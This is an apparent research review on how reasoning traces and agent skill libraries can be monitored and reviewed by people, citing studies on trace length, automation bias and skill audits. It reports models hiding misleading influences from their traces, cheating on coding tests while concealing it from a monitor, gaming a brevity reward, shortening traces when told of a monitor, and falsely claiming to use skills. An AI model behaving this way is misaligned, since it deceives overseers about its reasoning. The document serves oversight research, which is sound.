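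The traces themselves often became more misleading in cases where a small difference changes the model's answer. The original traces already lowered observers' accuracy on these cases by 2 to 3 points, and in 10 of the 15 trained versions, accuracy fell by another 3 to 8 points. In one trace from the original Olmo3-7B, the model considered a patient's low genetic risk, set it aside in favour of glucose, and answered no. It then answered yes for a patient who differed only in having medium genetic risk. All three observers predicted no with that trace and yes without it.

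Such details also determine whether a procedure applies. In the dice problem, the detail is whether both dice can show a 5. A trace that contains little about the details that would change the answer doesn't help a reviewer much in finding where a rule stops working.

### Two ways to hide an influence

Monitorability held up better. In one set of tests, the model advised a user whose opinions it could learn from a profile or from material such as emails, and the question was whether it had tailored its advice to those opinions. The trained models' traces were up to 70% shorter, but no trained model's monitorability score was more than 0.08 below its original's. A model can admit this kind of influence in one sentence, and even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

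The other tests added a misleading sentence to 150 medical questions. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With the 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop depended mainly on how much shorter a model's traces were than its original ones. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than the ThinkPrune version of Qwen3-8B but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the Qwen model. A reviewer therefore can't judge a trace by its length without knowing how long the model's traces used to be.

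Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the shortened traces hid the influence in two ways:

- **Leaving it out.** One question described a teenager with rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery, who needed the drug dantrolene. The added sentence said that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B gave that wrong answer both before and after training, but only the original model named the sentence as its reason. The trained one presented a purely clinical argument. Among answers that matched the misleading suggestion, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the sentence in 40% of cases after training and 6% before.
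- **Presenting it as confirmation.** Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but treated it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on clinical grounds. One trace reads "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

Some of the trained models were also easier to mislead. A claim about what doctors usually diagnose made the original Olmo3-7B choose the suggested answer 25 percentage points more often, and the GLP version 39 points more often. The researchers did not test agents on long tasks, because models small enough for them to train could not complete such tasks reliably.

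### Why the results on length differ

Earlier studies disagreed about whether pressure for brevity harms monitorability, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues. Guan and colleagues (2025) warned that it might remove important reasoning. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (March 2026), Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing traces above a fixed length. In *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025), MacDermott and colleagues found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to game the reward by reasoning in Chinese.

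These results are compatible. The two experiments each tried one penalty, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the damage depends heavily on how far a penalty shortens the traces. It also depends on what the monitor is looking for. A trace can mention a user's opinion in ten words but may need hundreds for a calculation, so the same penalty can remove the calculation and leave the mention of the opinion.

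Shorter reasoning can also lose signs of hesitation and self-correction. The training method in *ExpThink* (2026) cut words that mark them, such as "Wait" and "But", by 78.8% and reduced the number of reasoning steps from 218 to 81, while accuracy rose slightly. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people find errors in traces, some participants looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. Participants also complained that long traces overwhelmed them and that self-corrections made the argument hard to follow, so the same cuts could help some reviewers while removing a cue that others use.

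Some of the missing text may have been useless. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports experiments that cut traces off where the model appeared to have settled on an answer. These cuts preserved or improved the final answer more often than cuts elsewhere in the same traces. A reviewer who read the rest would have been checking comments on a decision the model had already made.

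Training a model to reason more briefly can also affect unrelated behaviour, because the same weights produce both. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that this training often made models less safe, more prone to invent facts, or less reliable in other languages. They also developed a version of the training that shortened traces by 19.3% with much smaller losses in these areas.

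A trace can be short even if nobody has rewarded brevity. OpenAI's November 2026 study found that better-trained base models were better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning could increase models' control over what their traces contain. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Gizmodo, telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its trace disproportionately. A reviewer therefore can't tell from length alone whether the problem was easy, the model knew a shortcut, or it was responding to a monitor.

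### Training a model to write informative traces

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to repair the damage with a further round of training. Their method rewards a trace for being informative about the output that follows it. The model makes several attempts at a question, and the system calculates how likely each output would be after its own trace and after the traces from the other attempts:

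reward = log(probability after its own trace ÷ average probability after all the traces) ÷ length of the output

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the ratio of 0.8 to the average is about 2.7 and the reward is positive. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero, because the trace would not help predict the output.

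The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes in what the model writes after a given trace, which discourages the model from giving words a private meaning. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to satisfy a particular one.

The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, and then applied their method. GPT-5.6-Luna rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed), and the researchers combined the two ratings into one score. The table shows how much of the lost score the method recovered and how much of the reduction in tokens remained.

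| Problem set | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The recovery exceeded half of the loss only on the kind of question used in training. The losses were also small. Shortening had lowered the GPQA score from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale, and training recovered about 0.18 points. The ratings measure how complete and readable a trace looks to a language model, and a trace could improve on both without helping a person find a mistake.

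A separate experiment did measure detection, starting with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the model's cheating before the extra training and 37.4% afterwards, with few false alarms. The share of attempts on which the model cheated also fell, from 86.3% to 26.6%.

The reward would not necessarily restore a missing derivation. A trace that reads "By combine cases, 12/36" is highly informative about the output because it makes the answer 12/36 almost certain, but it doesn't show the faulty step.

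### Traces that cite a procedure

The experiments on brevity used models that training had rewarded for writing less. A model that reads a procedure from a library can write less without any change to its weights, because the steps are already in its prompt. The loss of consistency that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found may not occur in that case.

A library could raise the faithfulness score while making answers worse. If a model always follows "add the cases", an observer who reads that rule in the trace can predict its mistakes on other dice problems.

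No study seems to have measured simulatability gain or monitorability on traces that are shorter because they cite stored procedures. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, came closest. They gave 12 models 300 logic puzzles, with and without a skill, and counted a model as relying on the skill if removing the skill changed its answer. After each answer, they asked the model which skills it had used.

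With the correct skill available, every model reported using it in at least 97% of runs, but removing it changed only between 1% and 56% of answers, depending on the model. The traces were little better as evidence. The skill changed the answer in 34% of 3,600 runs, and in 37% of the runs whose trace mentioned it by name. Only 8% of the runs in which the skill changed the answer had such a mention. When a language model read the skill and the trace and judged that the skill had changed the answer, it was right 31% of the time.

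This test misses cases where a model uses a rule but could reach the same answer without it. A model may apply inclusion–exclusion to the dice and get 11/36, then get 11/36 again by counting throws when the rule is removed. Hu and colleagues would count the reported use of the rule as false, though it may be true. This could happen often with procedures meant to save work on problems the model can already solve. The low figures for the traces are still a warning, because a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a rule's name about whether a fault in the rule changed the answer.

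The skill's name may also refer to the wrong instructions. GPT-5.4-nano solved 39% of the puzzles without a skill and gained 49 percentage points with the correct one. It gained 43 points when the same instructions appeared under another skill's name, but only 7 when different instructions appeared under the original name. It still reported using the skill in 85% of those last runs. If someone rewrites a library entry and keeps its name, traces will cite the old and new versions in the same way.

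Hu and colleagues also tested teams of models and asked each team which skills had contributed to its answer and where those skills came from. In runs where they had no skills, 11 of the 12 teams still named a skill or a source at least 95% of the time. The question prompted them to name something, so models may invent fewer references in ordinary work.

A log of which procedures an agent loaded is more reliable than the agent's own account, but it shows only what was available to the agent, not whether the agent followed it. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) reports that agents skip some of a skill's steps after reading it, and sometimes contradict them. Logs can also make a harmful procedure look useful. *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) compared programming tasks on which a model had looked up a skill with those on which it had not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 6.2 points higher on the tasks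 with a skill, but it had tended to look up skills on tasks it found easier. When it attempted those same tasks with no skills available, it scored 15.6 points higher than it had with them.

### A name in place of a derivation

The best argument for named references is that a reviewer can check a rule once instead of the same derivation in a thousand traces. The library entry is a fixed text that several people can examine, and a trace that cites it is shorter and easier to follow. Derivations also deserve less trust than they seem to, since a model may write one after reaching its answer, and even correct answers often come with invalid reasoning.

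However, a derivation can expose a mistake that a procedure's name hides. A careful reader who sees "6/36 + 6/36 = 12/36" can tell that two groups of throws are being added and may ask whether any throw belongs to both, while "By combine cases, 12/36" gives no reason to ask. Even a reader who looks up "combine cases" and finds it sound still has to check whether it applied to this problem.

The name may also only confirm what the model had already decided, as the colleagues' opinion did in the medical traces and as the rule seems to have done in the printed dice solution.

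How much this matters depends on what the reviewer wants to know. To check whether 11/36 is right, the reviewer needs a true rule, the condition for using it and the numbers, regardless of how the model found them. To find out why the model answered 12/36, and whether deleting an entry would prevent the error, the reviewer needs to know the cause. A citation is weak evidence of the cause. Running the model again without the entry gives much better evidence, though it may take several runs if the model's answers vary.

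A trace can keep most of the token savings and still be easy to check if it states the rule and its condition along with the name, as the model did when it divided by a fraction. A 30-token statement is 6% as long as a 500-token derivation. The statement would also show the reader which version of the rule the name refers to, although the model might still have reached its answer another way.

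## Can people review a library of learned procedures?

People can read a library of written procedures, but reading mainly helps them judge whether each entry is true. It is much less useful for predicting whether the model will use an entry on the right problems or how the entry will interact with others. Reading a large library also takes more time than most owners would spend on it, and people who get a steady stream of approval requests tend to approve nearly all of them.

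### Three things to check

An entry can have wrong content, a wrong trigger, or a bad effect on the rest of the library. Suppose a library contains this invented entry, with a description that the system uses for retrieval, followed by the instruction:

*Chance that at least one of two things happens.* For independent events with chances x and y, use x + y − xy.

The instruction is correct, and a reviewer who tries it on the two dice gets the right answer, 11/36. But the description doesn't mention independence, so the system will also offer the entry when someone draws one card and asks for the chance that it is a heart or a spade. Half the deck qualifies, so the answer is 1/2. The formula gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16, because it subtracts an overlap that doesn't exist. A model may or may not notice the word "independent" in the instruction and reject the entry.

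Suppose the library already contained the general rule, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), under a similar description. That rule gives the right answer for both the dice and the card. If the system retrieves only the closest match, it may retrieve the new entry instead of the general rule. Answers to card questions would then get worse, even though both entries are true and nobody changed the old one.

A reviewer can check an entry's content with only the entry and some knowledge of the subject. Checking the trigger also requires thinking of problems like the card question, where the entry looks relevant but isn't. Checking the entry's effect on the library requires knowing what else the system might retrieve.

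### How long the reading takes

The table shows how long one person would need to read some of the libraries described earlier, at one minute per entry and at the ten minutes per entry assumed in the break-even calculation.

| Library | Entries | One minute each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour handbook from MATH | 785 | 13 hours | 131 hours |
| Behaviour handbook from AIME | 1,457 | 24 hours | 243 hours |
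| Reasoning cards for programming | 42,564 | 709 hours | 7,094 hours |
| Reasoning cards for mathematics | 93,000 | 1,550 hours | 15,500 hours |

At a minute each, the AIME handbook takes three working days and the mathematics cards take about 39 working weeks.

One minute of review is enough only for easy entries. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether short AI-written answers matched a science article. People took 25 to 46 seconds per answer, depending on the help they had, and judged 81% to 86% of the answers correctly. They could compare each answer with the article or material drawn from it. A reviewer of a procedure often has nothing to compare it with and must work through an example, as with the false formula for the mixtilinear circle.

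These hours cover only the content. The AIME handbook's 1,457 entries form 1,060,696 pairs (1,457 × 1,456 ÷ 2). At one minute per pair, comparing them all would take about 17,700 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. Most pairs concern different subjects and don't need comparing, but a reviewer needs a way to find the pairs that compete.

### Finding and fixing a faulty skill

Developers usually look at a skill because something has gone wrong. Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLENS*, interviewed five people who create or maintain agent skills, including two engineers working in industry. The interviews revealed three difficulties:

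- Developers struggled to connect errors to skills and decide which to inspect first.
- To understand a single failure, they had to piece together old and new versions of the skill, the agent's trace and the final output.
- After a repair, they had to check whether it had broken cases that used to work.

The researchers then built SkillLens, which shows this evidence in linked views. A developer can compare two versions of a set of skills, see which test cases got better or worse, and open the text changes and traces behind any case. The system records separately whether a skill reached the agent and whether the agent carried it out, which helps distinguish a poor trigger from poor instructions. A language model suggests explanations and edits, which the developer accepts, changes or rejects before rerunning some or all of the cases.

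Twenty people with relevant experience took part in the test, ten using SkillLens and ten using a baseline of plain tables, raw records and a chat assistant. Both groups examined eight versions of a family of web-search skills and their results on 100 questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Participants had 40 minutes to choose a change in the results, explain it, revise a skill, rerun it and decide whether to keep the revision.

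| Measure | SkillLens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Top score for evidence and explanation | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time of those who finished | 24.7 minutes | 32.2 minutes |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 70 | 47 |
| Confident of having found the most important change | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Confident of having found the relevant evidence | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
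| Confident that the evidence supported their explanation | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Confident in their decision about the revision | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The researchers didn't separately score how well people found the responsible skill, so the experiment doesn't show that SkillLens helped with that. The explanations were about equally good in both groups. The researchers didn't test whether the difference in time could be due to chance. SkillLens users reported less mental effort, and this difference was statistically significant.

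The clearest difference in behaviour came after a repair, when SkillLens users checked whether the revision had helped or harmed other cases before keeping it. Several people in the baseline group kept a revision because it had fixed one or a few cases, although a larger pattern of errors remained. Yan, Lian and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that SkillLens led to better skills.

With SkillLens, people's confidence in their explanations rose much more than the quality of their evidence. In the baseline group, six of the ten people earned the top score for evidence, but none felt confident in their explanation. SkillLens may have given people justified confidence in sound work, or it may have made them more confident whether or not their work was sound. Groups of ten are too small to tell which.

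Review is slow even with good tools. At 24.7 minutes per entry, reviewing the AIME handbook would take 600 hours. Its one-line entries are simpler than a web-search skill, but their owner doesn't have eight versions and 100 scored test cases to consult.

### Following an agent through its trace

A reviewer who can follow an agent's trace can see when the agent used a skill and what happened next. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. The users wanted to see what the agent had done as well as its result, but they distrusted the agent's own summaries. They also complained that logs show a failed command without showing what led to it.

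The VibeTrace system draws a trace as a diagram, with a node for each step and failed steps in red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about real traces, five with the diagram and five with an ordinary log. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took an average of 44 seconds instead of 100.

Each question concerned one portion of a trace and told people what to look for, but a reviewer at work has to decide which of many traces to open without knowing whether any contains a mistake. Eight experienced users who tried VibeTrace on whole tasks didn't read everything. They usually started from the conversation, found the part that interested them and inspected its details. People who read selectively will often miss a wrong step that produces no visible failure.

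VibeTrace also turns users' corrections into skills. One user disliked the colours an agent had chosen for a web page, returned to an earlier step and told the agent to settle the design first. The system then wrote a skill instructing the agent to confirm the visual style before building any web page or app whose design is still open. The user's correction was about one project, and a model decided how widely to apply it. The interface shows where each skill came from and when it applies, so the user can check the model's judgment, but only by opening the entry and reading it.

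### Approving almost everything

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

Coding agents provide a good test because they constantly ask people for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requested actions are harmless, so approving them isn't necessarily careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

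The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check. But the decline over a session is a reason to worry about approving new library entries in long batches.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code. Of those who said they reviewed most or all of the code carefully, 61% still often approved some kinds of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after controlling for how much they used agents.

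Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what has changed, however, were less likely to carelessly approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands. A revised procedure can also come with a diff, which gives reviewers specific changes to check.

Many approval requests give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 105 of them to how users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, the request "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Approving a procedure by its name carries the same risk. Interviews with practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come more from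 fatigue or deadlines than from growing trust.

Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support. They switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of them, about 7%, and from wrong to right in 29. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong judgment more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

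*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence of bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. That is encouraging for a library of drug-dosing procedures reviewed by pharmacists, but less so for a general library whose reviewer has to judge procedures in fields as different as set theory and car insurance.

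The pathology experts had also made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. A tester who first sees a command in an approval request has no earlier judgment to stick to. A reviewer could copy the experts by solving a problem before reading the procedure for it.

Without such a step, people can accept an AI's answer almost unchanged. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of consulting an AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. In the first of three experiments, people were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without the AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people's confidence rose even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

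### Do explanations help a reviewer?

Irons and colleagues gave each person one of three kinds of help: the full article, the three passages most relevant to the answer, or an explanation by a second AI. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the researchers' averages.

| Help | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
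|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 60% |

The explanations were fast to read and persuasive, partly because the researchers had told the second AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. Participants believed it was checking the answers. A reviewer who reads a model's defense of its own library entries would be in much the same position.

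Reasoning traces help people judge an AI's answers better than one-sided explanations do, but mostly by helping them accept right answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed five groups of 25 people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
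|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. Their figures support this only for right answers, because people who saw the trace accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw the answer alone. People who saw arguments for and against the answer were best at catching wrong ones, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement amounts to about seven judgments and could be due to chance.

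Experts show a similar pattern. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When its diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with or without the reasoning. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, they followed that choice 80% of the time.

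A reviewer of procedures mainly needs help rejecting bad entries. These experiments suggest that more reasoning doesn't help with this, but source material may. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they were shown the passages. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that quoted the evidence didn't make people rely more on wrong advice in a fact-checking task. For a library entry, the equivalent would be the traces it came from and some problems on which it failed. A model's paragraph on why the entry is useful would probably make the reviewer faster and less accurate.

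### What users see

Developers know that a library exists, but a customer who asks a chatbot about a refund sees only the reply and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show these summaries instead of raw traces. Hu and colleagues found with logic puzzles that even the full trace rarely shows which procedure influenced the answer.

Products that act on a user's behalf show more, but only about their actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval requests that range from a bare "Allow this action?" to previews of file changes and whole plans. Most requests show a single line with the command. The user can see the action the agent is proposing, but not which stored procedure it came from. There is little documentation of how much products tell people about the libraries behind their answers.

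Users can't be expected to check a formula, but they often know whether the condition for using it fits their case. A line such as "This follows the rule for Texas policies" would let a driver from Ohio object. The product can show that line only if the library entry still contains the condition. The car insurance workflow in Kang and colleagues' study had lost its condition, so the product could not have displayed it.

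There is a good case for showing users less. The 40 behaviours that Didolkar and colleagues' system retrieves for one AIME question come to roughly 1,200 words, or five minutes of reading for every answer. Users would soon treat a list that long the same way they treat the permission requests. The list could also mislead them, because most of its entries may have had no effect on the answer. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an AI's explanation trusted the original answers more than people who saw the full article did. They rated the AI that wrote the answers 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for those who saw the article.

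Anthropic announced in October 2026 that most Claude apps would, by default, rely on an automated check instead of asking users to approve each action. People do seem to pay attention to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some users may reject a plan only because they changed their mind about the task, but a user who reads a plan can also notice that it is based on a wrong assumption about their situation.

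A product can show less by default and still let people see the rest. VibeTrace's users wanted to reach the details when they had a question. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were limits on what agents can do, a view of what they are doing, or a way to undo it. A product could leave the procedures out of its reply and keep their names and versions with the record of the conversation. If a customer reported a wrong answer, the developer could then find the procedures that might have caused it, and the customer would not need to have read them.

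## What checks help when nobody can read every procedure?

Automatic checks can catch many faulty procedures that nobody has read. Most depend on whether the model's answers were right, so they do little to catch a procedure that reaches right answers by bad reasoning. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, found repeated evidence that libraries of procedures benefit from checks on new procedures and repairs to old ones. But benchmarks often report only an agent's final performance, which makes it hard to tell how its library changed.

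### Admission thresholds

The first check comes before a procedure enters the library. One success may be a fluke, so a system can wait until the same pattern has worked several times. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect After Failure*, use such a rule in HiMeco, an agent that answers questions about simulated rooms, such as which of two objects is closer to a third. For each question it writes a short program that moves a camera and inspects the images. The system then looks for patterns that recur across programs, and a pattern becomes a candidate procedure if it meets two thresholds:

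number of episodes containing the pattern ≥ 2

share of those episodes that succeeded ≥ 60%

An episode is one question about one room, and it counts once no matter how many attempts the agent makes. If the pattern appears in two episodes, both must succeed, but if it appears in three, two are enough.

For most kinds of question, an attempt counts as a success only if the answer is right and the agent's evidence passes a check. For example, a comparison of distances must cite at least two views from different camera positions. The check covers the form and consistency of the evidence, but not whether the agent interpreted the images correctly.

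In HiMeco, new procedures start on trial. The system later suspends a procedure if it often fails to run, too often produces evidence that fails the check, or leads to right answers in fewer than 60% of the episodes where the evidence passes. With GPT-5.6, HiMeco's average accuracy rose from 56.9% to 69.2% over four rounds on the same 208 episodes. The researchers tested removing the whole procedure library but didn't test different thresholds.

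The thresholds are low. The agent already answered about 57% of questions correctly before it had learned anything, so a pattern that made no difference would succeed in both of two episodes about 32% of the time (0.57 × 0.57). Requiring more episodes wouldn't help while the required success rate stays at 60%, because such a pattern would succeed in at least six of ten episodes about 56% of the time. A better rule would compare a pattern's success rate with the agent's success rate on similar questions without it.

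These thresholds screen out one-off successes and patterns that usually fail. They would let in "add the cases" if three of the first five questions it appeared in involved events that can't happen together. They would also let in any method that reaches right answers by invalid steps, because each right answer counts as a success.

### Contracts and tests

A system can also state what following a procedure should look like and test whether the agent did it. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, store each procedure as a contract with four parts:

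- The meaning includes the principle, when to apply it, and constraints that later edits may not change.
- The steps are ordinary written instructions.
- The rubric lists conditions that software can test, such as required actions, forbidden actions and when to stop.
- The version history links each change to the runs that prompted it.

A language model writes the rubric by turning parts of the meaning into patterns that software can search for in the task, the agent's actions and the environment's responses. For household tasks, the software can also count events and check their order. Each condition has a weight, and a run passes if it breaks no mandatory condition and the conditions it meets make up at least 70% of the total weight.

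The system then compares this verdict with the outcome of the task. If a run passes the rubric but fails the task, the rubric may be too loose. If a run fails the rubric but completes the task, the rubric may be too strict. Ma and colleagues describe a revision of each kind:

- One procedure tells the agent to keep track of how many objects it still needs. A run passed the rubric although the agent had collected only one of two objects, so the system added a count of distinct objects.
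- Another tells the agent not to recheck places it has already searched. Its rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a loop and rejected a successful run, so the system raised the limit to three.

The system accepts a revision only after replaying the old and new rubrics on stored runs. Compared with the old rubric, the new one must not mismatch outcomes more often, reject a larger share of successful runs, or do worse on average across successes and failures. This standard is modest, and the revised loop rule still rejected two-thirds of the successful runs used to test it.

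Without the replay check, the system made 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one of these measures worse. With the check, it made ten revisions, and the agent completed 95.3% of household tasks instead of 75.0%. Part of that difference may come from the agent's model, because the system trains it while building the library. Ma and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, keeping the final model fixed and changing only the library. The agent completed 78.6% of tasks with no library, 89.0% with the original library and 95.3% with the final one.

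The tests cover only part of what a procedure means because they use only actions and observations. Ma and colleagues leave out the agent's thoughts so that an agent can't pass a test by planning a step and never taking it. For the dice problem, a rubric could require the agent to run a script that lists all 36 throws. The record would show whether the agent ran the script, but not whether it used the result or understood why the double 5 matters. The contract can include a warning that cases may overlap, but software can't test the warning unless the model finds a visible action to stand for it.

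The agent can also use new procedures before they have any tests. Skill-V never deletes a procedure, so it can only narrow the use of one that is wrong from the start.

Bad reasoning that leads to a right answer can weaken a good test. Suppose a rubric requires the agent to check for overlap before adding two probabilities. The agent skips the check when finding the probability that two dice total 2 or 12, and correctly answers 2/36. The run fails the rubric but the answer is right, so the system treats the mismatch as evidence that the requirement is too strict. If its stored runs include few questions with overlapping cases, the replay check may let it drop the requirement.

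### Comparing runs with and without a procedure

Two agents can get the same score while working very differently. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt each of 49 software tasks twice, once with a skill written for the task and once without. Their program turns each run into a list of events (reading, writing, running code, searching and thinking) and divides the list into phases, such as writing code and testing it. It matches the phases of the two runs, then pairs steps whose stated reasoning is similar, and records where the actions differ.

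The average share of tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points, and on 45 of the 49 tasks it did not change. One reason is that on 37 tasks the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill. Yet the audit found 696 differences in behaviour. Fixed rules assigned 522 labels to these differences, and one difference could have several.

| Label | Meaning | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
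| Edge-case prompting | The skill reminds the agent of a case that is easy to miss | 3.8 |
| Surface anchoring | The agent copies text from the skill that doesn't suit the project | 3.8 |
| Concept bleed | The agent adds things that the task didn't ask for | 2.0 |
| Redundant exploration | The agent does extra work and reaches the same result | 0.9 |
| Procedural scaffolding | The skill supplies steps that the agent would have left out | 0.2 |

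On one task about writing safer shell scripts, the skill raised the share of tests passed from 73% to 91%. Ten of the 16 labels on that task were for surface anchoring, because the agent had copied the skill's template almost word for word. Some of the copied lines were right, so the label doesn't always mean harm. But an agent that copies a template will probably also copy it on a project where it doesn't fit, and the test score doesn't measure that risk.

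The audit missed the one clear case of harm. On a prompt-design task, the share of tests passed fell from 100% without the skill to 80% with it. The skill ended with a step to commit and document the work, and the agent using it stopped there, while the agent without it went on to check its work. The program recorded nine differences between these runs but labelled none of them, because stopping too early isn't one of its five patterns.

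Zhou and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. Two runs without any skill would also differ, but we don't know by how much, so we can't tell how many of the 696 differences came from the skills. The researchers also didn't compare the labels with human judgments.

This kind of audit is the most likely to reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer, because it compares how the agent worked in two runs. On the question about a total of 2 or 12, the agent might list the throws when it doesn't have the faulty rule and simply add two fractions when it does. The program could record that difference, but it has no label for a missing condition, so a developer would still have to inspect the two runs, perhaps with a tool such as SkillLens.

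### Testing how procedures interfere

Auditing procedures one at a time can't show what happens when two of them compete. *SkillSeam* (Kang, 2026) started with a well-organised collection of 16 skills and introduced one flaw after another, usually testing each version on 32 tasks. Two of the flaws, a duplicate skill and overlapping claims, needed separate tests with only two skills.

| Flaw | Effect |
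|---|---|
| Moving background detail into the main instructions | Skill text loaded per task rose by 60%, with no loss of accuracy |
| Breaking a reference to another part of the system | Total tokens rose by 64% |
| Adding a skill that does the same job under another name | The agent chose the duplicate on 15 of 32 tasks, up from 0 |
| Letting two skills claim the same operations | The agent reported a conflict in 14 of 16 checks, up from 0 |
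| Replacing specific triggers with vague ones | Conflicts over which skill to use rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30 |
| Merging a small skill into another and splitting a large one | Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 78.1% |

The drop in accuracy in the last row is four tasks out of 32, so chance may account for some of it. The changes in which skill the agent chose are much too large to be chance. In the test with the duplicate skill, Kang also worded each of 16 requests in two ways, such as "record one personal expense" and "log one personal purchase". The agent chose a different skill for the second wording in eight of the 16 pairs.

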